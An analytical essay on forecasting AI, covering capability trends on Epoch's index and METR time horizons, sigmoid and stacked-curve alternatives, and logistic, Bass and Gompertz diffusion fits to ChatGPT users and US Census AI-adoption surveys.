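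Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The last record in that analysis is Claude Fable 5's 162.5, in June 2026. The fitted line predicted that a new record on 3 September would score 165.3, with a 90 percent interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch later scored it at 167. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

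### Did reasoning models change the slope?

Reasoning models are the best test of whether a trend holds when a new method arrives, because both measures cover the years before and after them. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The ratio of the new slope to the old is uncertain (90 percent interval 1.3 to 3.1), but two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on the test.

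The date fits poorly with the view that one technique caused the change. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and just outside its 90 percent interval, which ends on 19 August. In the data behind this estimate, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro set the records between the estimated break and that release, and none of them is a reasoning model. On METR's measure, however, Epoch dates the acceleration to October 2024, which fits the one-technique view much better.

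Epoch AI's April 2026 report on the jump from reasoning models compared eight curves by how well each predicted later data from earlier data. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In the latest ECI data, the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the other, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the older pace, and then rises more than twice as fast.

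Three changes came at about the same time: reinforcement learning became a larger part of post-training, developers used more computation when running models, and models began to write out their reasoning. Epoch's data cannot separate their effects. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests, because all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

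A forecaster who extrapolated the trend just before o1-preview would have missed most of the later gains. A straight line through the five record models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 rises by 2.3 points a year and gives a record of 133 for June 2026, when the actual record was 162.5. Including models from before GPT-4 would have helped, since Epoch's longer dataset gives 8.3 points a year up to April 2024. Even at that pace, the record would have been about 141 in November 2025, when the best model scored 154 on that dataset's version of the index.

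METR's measure gave a better forecast, but it was still too low. When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about an hour. At that pace, the longest horizon would have reached about three and a half hours by February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month. METR had warned in the original paper that growth might have accelerated since 2024. Progress continued with the new method, but it was faster than the old trend predicted.

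### A sigmoid that peaked in June 2025

Other forecasters expected progress to slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data fit a sigmoid (logistic) curve at least as well as an exponential. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the paper as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025.

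Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error in minutes, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison heavily favours the sigmoid. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, where a twofold error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. In minutes, only the last few models matter much. If a curve gives 10 minutes instead of 5 for GPT-4, the squared error is 25, while being 10 percent off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 300. The sigmoid also has an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two errors is unfair and say they are offering a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, not refuting it.

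Later models are strong evidence against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. Near that point, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, both on METR's original tasks, so the curve's ceiling must be about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its uncertainty interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Opus 4.6, measured on a changed set of tasks, reached about 12 hours. That is more than three times the ceiling, a gap far larger than the change of tasks is likely to explain.

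### Stacked curves

The paper's more interesting model gives base ability and reasoning separate sigmoids and multiplies them:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big)$$

Here h is the horizon, d the release date, b the base ability and r the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The two γ's are fitted weights. The base curve inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. On this account, gains from base models were slowing just as reasoning became the main source of growth, so the combined curve looked like a single exponential.

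Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about such stacks. Suppose that the contributions of k technologies multiply together and the technologies pass their inflection points one after another. Before the first inflection, each contributes a factor that grows like e<sup>x</sup> with time x, so the product grows like e<sup>kx</sup>. Each technology that saturates removes one of these factors, so with three technologies the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to zero. A fixed stack therefore slows well before it stops growing, and steady exponential growth requires new technologies to be added as old ones saturate.

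Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau follows from fixing the number of technologies in advance. They leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, which is the question that extrapolating the trend was meant to avoid. The fitted model's forecast is also less precise than the two dates suggest, because 15 data points have to determine two curves and how they combine.

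This version is harder to test than the simple sigmoid. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026. At METR's original pace, o3's 94 minutes would grow to about seven and a half hours by then, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. Both projections were therefore too low, but the plateau comes later, in a range where METR's tasks no longer give reliable values. The ECI continued along its line through September, three months after the projected inflection. That is some evidence against a sharp slowdown but very little against a gradual one.

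### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity also limits confidence in the exponential fit. The table compares three hypothetical curves that start at 10 minutes and initially double at the same pace.

| Doubling periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 160 hours | Ceiling of 40 hours |
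|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 5 | 5.3 hours | 5.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 6 | 10.7 hours | 10.0 hours | 8.4 hours |
| 8 | 43 hours | 34 hours | 21 hours |
| 10 | 171 hours | 83 hours | 32 hours |

After five doubling periods, the three curves range from 283 to 320 minutes. METR's current estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, so a forecaster could not tell the curves apart using a measurement this imprecise. METR's new tasks changed its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11 percent, which is about as large as the gap between the highest and lowest curves. After five more doubling periods, the highest curve is more than five times the lowest.

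More models would narrow the range somewhat, but errors in the human times affect all the models together. The fit becomes informative about the ceiling only when the horizon is a substantial fraction of it. A forecaster can still use outside knowledge, such as limits on computation, to argue for a particular ceiling.

### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes such a trend in a larger model. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon until it is long enough that an AI system could do all of a leading company's programming. Before that point, AI does part of the programming, which speeds up research and makes later doublings come sooner. After that point, the model covers research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and how much automated research can accelerate itself.

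If full automation of programming requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and the present horizon is 16 hours, the horizon must double seven times. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at METR's original estimate of seven months each. If the true requirement is ten times higher, that adds 13 months at the faster rate or 23 at the slower one. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, starting from four months, the 28 months shrink to 21. Of these assumptions, the required horizon has the least evidence, since no one has observed a system that can replace a company's programmers.

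Coding uplift, the factor by which AI raises programmers' output, determines how much the doublings speed up. Individual uplift can be a poor guide to a company's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI used in development, also with much uncertainty. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

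The estimated trend also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in slope, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may also come from catching up. On Epoch's index, its best model was three points behind the record in late November 2025 and held the record the following June. Between those dates, Anthropic's best score rose at about 23 points a year, and the overall record rose at about 17.

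Forecasters also extrapolate revenue, for example to estimate when AI companies will earn as much as all the workers in an occupation are paid. Revenue indicates whether customers find the systems useful, but it depends on diffusion as well as capability, so it can keep rising after a method has stopped improving.

Extrapolating a smooth curve doesn't account for a missing breakthrough, so a forecaster has to add that possibility separately. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that automated programming needs a new method, and that such methods arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year. If the search starts only after the 28 months are over, the expected wait rises by 18 months. If the search is already under way, the expected wait rises by about 11 months. The median stays at 28 months in both cases, because there is a 70 percent chance of no delay. Forecasters can therefore publish the same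 median even if they disagree widely about whether today's methods are enough.

The benchmark might also fail to measure the missing ability. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That implies a time horizon of a few hours at most, while METR's tasks give at least 16 hours. The agents' rate of improvement looks better than their current level, since they now complete 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. But employees may have changed which tasks they delegate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds much slower growth at an 80 percent success rate and argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate practical ability. If the remaining difficulty is judgement, a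 trend that is accurate for well-defined tasks can still give the wrong date for automating research.

### Whether a new method would continue the line

Alexander's claim that laboratories would quickly find a replacement if language models stalled also supports extrapolation. In Astral Codex Ten, he concludes that the best forecast extends current progress even if language models never reach human-level AI, because a new method would probably start where they stop and continue at the same rate. He expects a shorter delay than the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT, because most of that time went into building larger systems, and laboratories could now give a new method enormous computation immediately.

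Reasoning models support the last point, since o1-mini set an ECI record on the day of its release, but they fit the rest less well. Models without reasoning were still improving, and GPT-4.5 extended their trend line five months later. Reasoning models started above that line and progressed at more than twice the rate. Alexander's rule would have been too pessimistic in this case, but the higher start and faster progress are evidence that the slope depends on which inventions arrive.

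An extrapolator can reply that the trend can continue without frequent breakthroughs. The ECI record rose about 30 points in the two years after o1-mini, and neither Alexander's list nor Freethink's includes a breakthrough since reasoning. One invention, followed by small improvements and more computation, was apparently enough. But developers began with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total budgets. They can't keep doing so once reinforcement learning takes up most of the computation.

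The other condition is that computation keeps growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and computation for the other 54. If the two shares add up, METR's 131-day doubling time would lengthen to about 180 days if computation grew half as fast, and to 285 if it stopped growing. If algorithms stopped improving but computation kept growing, the doubling time would be 243 days. Progress could slow even more than this if computation stopped growing, because the largest algorithmic gains appear to increase with scale.

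METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident in the conclusion. The finding also covers only 12 months, much less than the two to four years needed for seven more doublings.

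## Fitting diffusion curves to AI adoption

Extrapolating capabilities forecasts what AI systems will be able to do, but not how many people and firms will use them. Forecasters estimate use by fitting past adoption data with a curve that levels off at some ceiling. As with capability trends, that ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data.

### From copying to the logistic curve

Use of a finished method can grow exponentially at first because copying the method takes far less work than inventing it. After OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT, each additional user required more computation but no new discovery. Users also bring in other users by showing the product to friends and colleagues, and firms adopt it because their competitors have.

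Suppose that each user would persuade r people a year if nobody else had adopted the product yet. N users would then bring in rN people a year, which is exponential growth. But some of the people they talk to already use the product. If K people will ever use it, and each of them is equally likely to meet any other, a fraction N/K of those contacts are already users. Only the remaining fraction, 1 − N/K, can still join. Multiplying rN by this fraction gives the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), whose solution is

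$$N(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where t<sub>0</sub> is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. A rearranged version is easier to fit:

$$\ln\frac{N}{K-N}=r(t-t_0)$$

If the forecaster assumes a value for K, the left side follows a straight line over time, and two observations are enough to calculate r and t<sub>0</sub>. Adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, which is almost nine years if r is 0.5 and just over two if r is 2.

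### The Bass and Gompertz models

The logistic equation cannot explain how adoption begins. If N is zero, nobody is there to persuade anyone, and growth is zero forever. Frank Bass, who studied marketing, solved this in 1969 by adding a second source of new users:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=\left(p+q\frac{N}{K}\right)(K-N)$$

K − N is the number of people who have not yet adopted. Each of them adopts at a rate p because of outside influence, such as advertising or news, and at a further rate qN/K by imitating existing users. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic one, with r equal to q. With illustrative values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, adoption reaches 3.6 percent of the ceiling after one year, 33 percent after five and 81 percent after ten. Growth is fastest after 6.2 years, when adoption is at 46 percent of the ceiling. A larger p makes the start faster and the later acceleration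 weaker.

A model of ChatGPT's launch needs a term like p. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI announced a million users after five days, and the bank UBS estimated about 100 million monthly users in January 2023. News coverage probably brought in many of them. However, the article's weekly user figures begin only in November 2023, so they can't show how much of the early growth came from news and how much from imitation. Bass also designed his model for first purchases of durable goods, so it doesn't account for people who use ChatGPT one week and stop the next.

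The Gompertz curve is another S-shape, with an earlier slowdown and a longer approach to the ceiling:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=cN\ln\frac{K}{N},\qquad N(t)=Ke^{-be^{-ct}}$$

Here b determines how far below the ceiling adoption starts, and c determines how quickly growth slows. The largest yearly increase on the Gompertz curve comes at 37 percent of the ceiling, compared with 50 percent on the logistic curve. A forecaster can choose between the two by looking at the percentage growth rate, which falls linearly as the number of users rises in the logistic model and by the same proportion every year in the Gompertz model.

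A Gompertz curve often fits better than a logistic curve when the most willing people adopt early and each further group is harder to win over. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing data from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households and found that younger and richer households took up ChatGPT much faster than older and poorer ones. The gap was still widening at the end of 2024. This contradicts the logistic curve's assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If one group approaches its ceiling while another has barely started, total growth can slow and later recover.

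### Corn, coal mines and countries

The economist Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve a standard tool in 1957 with a study of hybrid corn in the United States. He fitted a separate curve for each region and compared the ceiling (the share of corn land at which adoption leveled off), the speed of growth, and the date when planting reached 10 percent of the ceiling. Some regions started years later than others because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality and seed companies entered the most profitable markets first. Farmers adopted hybrids faster, and on a larger share of their land, where the extra profit was greater.

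Edwin Mansfield applied a similar model in 1961 to twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Firms imitated each other faster when an innovation was more profitable, and more slowly when it required a larger investment. Both studies treat r and K as results of costs and profits, so a cheaper or better version of a technology can change them.

In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn extended the comparison to countries. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that adoption came on average 45 years after invention, with much shorter lags for newer technologies. The average includes technologies from the nineteenth century, so it is a poor guide to software that people can open on a phone they already own.

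A survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont shows how quickly adoption can happen. Contractor and Reyes report in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026) that fewer than 10 percent used generative AI for their studies before spring 2023, about 39 percent by that autumn and 82.5 percent in the winter of 2024–25. A steep S-curve, logistic with a ceiling of 90 percent and an r of a little over 2, comes close to all three figures, although Contractor and Reyes contrast the students' adoption with the S-shaped curves of most technologies. The students already had the devices and paid nothing, so two of the usual obstacles to adoption were missing.

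### Techniques, products and intensity of use

Griliches's farmers adopted a product, but in AI at least three things spread, each with its own speed and ceiling. Developers take up a technique, people start using a product, and firms use AI for a growing share of their work.

For techniques, one useful measure of diffusion is the lag between closed models, which only their owner can run, and open models, which any developer can download and modify. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. This lag measures how soon other developers can build on a given level of capability, but not how many do.

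*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting developers' activity. It tracks the models published for each language on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while the least served languages gained about four.

Occhini and colleagues also estimated how many people had at least one ready-to-use conversational model in their language from 2020 to 2024, and fitted a Gompertz curve. Mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars all followed an S-shape. Language models rose much earlier (b = 0.927, c = 1.31), which they call "hyper-growth". In the standard Gompertz formula, however, a curve with b = 0.927 starts at 40 percent of its ceiling, just past the point of fastest growth, so it slows down throughout the period. The curve also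 measures availability, which can jump by hundreds of millions of people when a company releases one multilingual model, even if none of them use it.

Intensity of use is harder to define, and different measures give very different results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) adds a version of the Census Bureau's figure that gives large employers more weight.

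| Measure of AI use in the United States | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it for work in the previous week | November 2025 | 35% | Allen |
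| Workers who used it for work every day that week | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Most of the differences come from what each survey counts. About 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ over half of all workers and use AI the most. Counting firms therefore gives a much lower figure than counting workers. Neither count measures how much work AI does. Bonney and colleagues find that AI use within firms often covers three or fewer worker tasks, and that employees sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it.

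*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. The share of firms using AI could therefore approach its ceiling while the amount of use is still far below its own.

The share of people who have ever used a product can be equally misleading. At Middlebury, 82.5 percent of students used AI for their studies, but only 10.6 percent did so daily or almost daily, and 23.5 percent used it a few times a semester. A curve fitted to total use is nearly flat by now, but a curve for daily use has most of its growth ahead if daily use becomes normal. Among US workers, daily use grew by 32 percent in the year to November 2025, almost exactly as fast as overall use, so the typical worker who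 used AI was not using it noticeably more often than a year earlier.

Paying customers are another sign of intensity. According to IT之家, OpenAI had about 59 million paying users in February 2026, including business accounts, and more than 100 million in early December. Their number grew by about 70 percent while weekly users grew by about a third.

### A ceiling for ChatGPT

Four announcements of ChatGPT's weekly user count cover almost three years. Dividing the change in the count's natural logarithm by the years elapsed gives a yearly growth rate. A rate of 0.69 means the count doubles in a year.

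| Period | Weekly users, start to end | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2023 to end of March 2025 | 100 to 500 million | 1.15 |
| End of March to early October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | 0.91 |
| Early October 2025 to late September 2026 | 800 to 1,200 million | 0.41 |

In a logistic model, the growth rate falls in a straight line as users increase and reaches zero at the ceiling. A line through these three rates, each plotted against the average number of users in its period, reaches zero at 1.46 billion. Fitting the logistic curve directly to the four figures gives a ceiling of 1.48 billion and an r of 1.42, and the curve is within about 3 percent of every figure. On this estimate, ChatGPT has already reached about four fifths of its maximum number of weekly users.

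The curve fits well mainly because it has three adjustable parameters and only four data points to fit. Small changes in the method move the estimated ceiling by hundreds of millions.

| Curve | Figures used | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | November 2023, March 2025 and October 2025 | 2.09 billion |
| Logistic | The same three and 1 billion in early August 2026 | 1.18 billion |
| Logistic | The same three and 1.2 billion in late September 2026 | 1.48 billion |
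| Logistic | March 2025, October 2025 and September 2026 | 1.35 billion |
| Gompertz | All four figures from 2023 to September 2026 | 2.52 billion |

The first row is the fit that a forecaster could have made in October 2025. It would have predicted a billion users by late January 2026 and 1.44 billion by late September. ChatGPT reached a billion about half a year late and was 17 percent short of the September prediction. OpenAI had far better data but made a similar mistake. In late July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), the company was about to reach a billion seven months later than it had first projected. PYMNTS attributes slower growth in autumn 2025 to competition and to users' dislike of GPT-5. A curve fitted to earlier numbers could not have predicted either.

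The fit in the second row failed even sooner. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports the August announcement of a billion weekly users. A logistic fit at that point put the ceiling at 1.18 billion, and ChatGPT exceeded it within two months. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) puts the increase over those two months at 200 million users. Growth had fallen to about 0.25 a year between February and August, then rose above 1, about as fast as in 2024. The 12-month average of 0.41 combines the near-standstill with the jump that followed.

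The jump followed OpenAI's changes to the free product, made along with the August announcement, which gave free users a newer model and removed the limit on text messages. The timing suggests that easier access brought in people who had been outside the previous ceiling, although the user figures alone can't establish the cause. Growth then slowed. OpenAI still gave the number as 1.2 billion on 2 November, and as more than 1.2 billion a month later.

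Rounding adds more uncertainty. OpenAI announces round numbers, often as "more than" some threshold. If the true figure in September was 1.15 or 1.25 billion, the straight-line estimate of the ceiling moves by about 90 million in either direction. Rounding also prevents a clear choice between the logistic and Gompertz curves. The typical error is 2 percent for the logistic curve and 4 percent for the Gompertz, but a figure of 800 million rounded to the nearest hundred million could be off by 6 percent. The logistic curve predicts 1.41 billion weekly users in September 2027 and the Gompertz predicts 1.63 billion, so another year of data may show which fits better.

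A ceiling for weekly users also doesn't apply to monthly users. ChatGPT's apps reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, about three months before the service reached a billion weekly users. Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reports more than a billion for its assistant. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, these numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly count.

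### When half of US firms will use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is better suited to curve fitting, because the bureau repeats it every two weeks and publishes the results whether or not they are impressive. The consultancy Kent Applied copies the bureau's data into *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which shows that the share of firms that used AI in any business function rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

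Single surveys are noisy. For example, the share fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two surveys in early 2026. The first three surveys average 17.4 percent, centred on 30 November, and the last three before early October average 24.1 percent, centred on 20 September. The forecaster then has to assume a ceiling.

With a ceiling of 100 percent, ln(N/(K − N)) rises from −1.56 to −1.15 in 0.805 years, so r is 0.51. The expression reaches zero at 50 percent adoption, which would take another 1.15/0.51 ≈ 2.3 years, so half of US firms would use AI by the end of 2028. With a ceiling of 60 percent, r is 0.61, and the expression has to rise from −0.40 to 1.61 for adoption to reach 50 percent. That would take 3.3 years, so half of firms would use AI by the start of 2030.

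| Data used | 50% of firms, if the ceiling is 100% | 50% of firms, if the ceiling is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Averages around 30 November 2025 and 20 September 2026 | End of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
| Averages around 3 May and 20 September 2026 | July 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Rounded figures of 18% in December 2025 and 22% in August 2026 | End of 2029 | May 2031 |

Rounding delays the forecasts by a year or more, because it reduces the December-to-August rise from 4.6 points to 4. Using only recent data gives earlier dates, because adoption has sped up since May. A logistic curve with a fixed r does not allow for that speedup, so either r or the ceiling has increased, or the speedup is partly noise.

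The choice of ceiling hardly affects the forecast for the next year. For September 2027, the two curves in the first row of the table give 34 and 33 percent, a smaller gap than sometimes appears between consecutive surveys. For January 2032, they give 82 and 57 percent, so a forecast that far ahead needs evidence about the ceiling from something other than the curve fits.

Large firms provide some evidence of where the ceiling on AI adoption lies. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, averaged over the six surveys to early October. In every size group below 50 employees, 21 to 24 percent did. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 39.7 percent for the information sector in spring 2026. If other firms eventually follow these leaders, the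 ceiling is well above 40 percent. But more than half of US firms have fewer than five employees, so the national ceiling depends mostly on whether very small businesses find a use for AI.

The measured adoption rate will almost certainly never reach 100 percent. In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of survey respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. If that share stays the same, the measured rate cannot exceed about 90 percent, even if every firm uses AI.

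The survey's question about the next six months provides a check that doesn't require fitting a curve. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms' answers in the winter of 2025–26 implied an adoption rate of 22 percent within six months. The measured rate in July 2026 was almost exactly that. Firms' answers were less reliable when the technology was newer. According to TechInformed's description of *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share of users to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent.

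### Changed questions and false plateaus

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". By that measure, adoption among large firms seemed to have peaked, falling from about 14 percent in July 2025 to 12 percent by the end of August. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the share of all employees using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". A logistic curve fitted to the large-firm data would have shown a ceiling of roughly 14 percent.

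Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, found an acceleration in the same survey. He fitted two joined lines to the share of all firms using AI and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He calls this result exploratory because he estimated the date of the change from the data. Both readings can be correct, since the earlier one gives large employers more weight and concentrates on the last few months, while Poleg's covers two years and counts every firm equally.

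In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old wording had missed uses in finance, sales and customer service, and had confused software companies that don't think of themselves as producing goods. With the broader question, measured adoption almost doubled to 18 percent. Among large firms it was about 30 percent by February 2026, more than twice the supposed ceiling of 14 percent, and kept rising. The new data cannot show whether use in producing goods and services had stalled, because the bureau stopped asking about it.

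A forecaster who joined the two series would make the opposite mistake and overestimate growth. The old question gave an adoption rate of about 10 percent in September 2025, and the new one gave 17.3 percent in mid-November. Treating that jump as growth toward a ceiling of 100 percent implies that half of US firms would have used AI by March 2026. The actual figure that month was 19 percent. Multiplying the old data by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of the new wording varied by industry. Allen finds that it raised the measured rate by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. The safest approach is to estimate growth separately for each series.

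The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by a note explaining the old name. The first two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, close to the previous 24.6 percent. This suggests the new name made little difference, although two surveys are too few to rule out an effect of a percentage point.

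Even with constant wording, a fall in use does not have to mean that adoption has reached its ceiling. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, model adoption as the sum of a novelty effect that fades and a useful core that grows:

$$A(t)=N_0e^{-\alpha t}+U_{\max}\left(1-e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

N<sub>0</sub> is the initial level of use out of curiosity, U<sub>max</sub> is the eventual level of useful adoption, and α and β are the rates at which curiosity-driven use fades and useful adoption grows. With N<sub>0</sub> = 14 percent, U<sub>max</sub> = 60 percent, α = 1 per year and β = 0.1 per year, adoption falls from 14 to 11 percent in the first 11 months and then rises towards 60 percent. Logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves can't produce such a dip. Alpay and Alpay test their model mostly on artificial data, so their results show that a temporary decline is possible,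 but not that it explains the Census figures.

### Assumed and rising ceilings

Some recent papers assume the shape of the adoption curve instead of estimating it. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses logistic curves to predict how quickly AI agents will take over whole jobs in five US regions. After considering indicators such as patents, investment and job advertisements, Gupta and Kumar set the growth rate r at 0.85 for the San Francisco area and 0.48 for New York, with ceilings of 92 and 78 percent.

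Their outside evidence limits the growth rate r only to between 0.25 and 2.1. Adoption would take almost 18 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling at the lower value, and about two years at the higher one. Their dates are also hard to reconcile with survey data. They place the midpoint of the San Francisco curve in spring 2024, which implies that agents able to complete entire workflows had already reached 46 percent adoption there. In September 2024, only about 6 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used any kind of AI to produce goods or services. San Francisco was surely ahead of the country and the Census question was narrow, but these two facts probably don't explain an eightfold difference.

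In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) uses a ceiling that changes over time. He sets a limit for each industry by scoring how much of its work AI could do, and raises these limits as AI models improve. Investment banking scores more than twice as high as construction. He also divides adoption into three successive waves, each with its own logistic curve. A moving ceiling fits ChatGPT's growth in August and September 2026 better than a fixed one does. Barr's numbers are much less certain, since he assigned many of the scores himself and checked them against the profits of only ten companies.

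Slowing growth may not mean that adoption is about to level off, because the ceiling K may be rising. If K grows at a constant rate g, smaller than r, the number of users in the logistic model settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of the ceiling and then grows at the rate g. With the r of 1.42 from the ChatGPT fit and a ceiling that rises by 10 percent a year, the number of users would settle at 93 percent of the ceiling and keep growing by 10 percent a year. While growth is slowing from 100 percent a year to 40, this curve looks almost the same as one with a fixed ceiling. The two become easy to tell apart only after the fixed-ceiling curve should have gone flat.

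## Combining invention and diffusion in one forecast

An adoption curve begins with a product that people can already use. To forecast the spread of a method nobody has invented yet, a forecaster also has to allow for the time until it is invented and the time developers need to turn it into a product.

### Adding up the stages

If W is the wait for the breakthrough, L the lag before a usable product, and D the time adoption takes to reach a chosen level, the total is

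$$T=W+L+D$$

At 0.2 breakthroughs a year, the median wait, W, is 3.5 years. The lag from invention to product, L, is 5 years in this example, about the time between the Transformer and ChatGPT. The diffusion time, D, is based on a logistic growth rate of 0.8 a year, which lies between the rates fitted to US firms (0.51) and to ChatGPT (1.42). At that rate, adoption rises from 1 to 50 percent of possible users in ln(99)/0.8, or 5.7 years. The median total is about 14 years, so counting from the end of 2026, half of possible users would have the new method in early 2041.

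The lag starts at the first convincing result, which is also the date the worked list uses for each breakthrough. Wissner-Gross's 18-year gap between an algorithm and its success comes before that date, so adding it would count the same delay twice.

Even a breakthrough tomorrow would take 10.7 years to reach half of its users. The total has a 10 percent chance of being under 11.3 years and a 10 percent chance of being over 22.3. All of this spread comes from W, because the example treats L and D as known.

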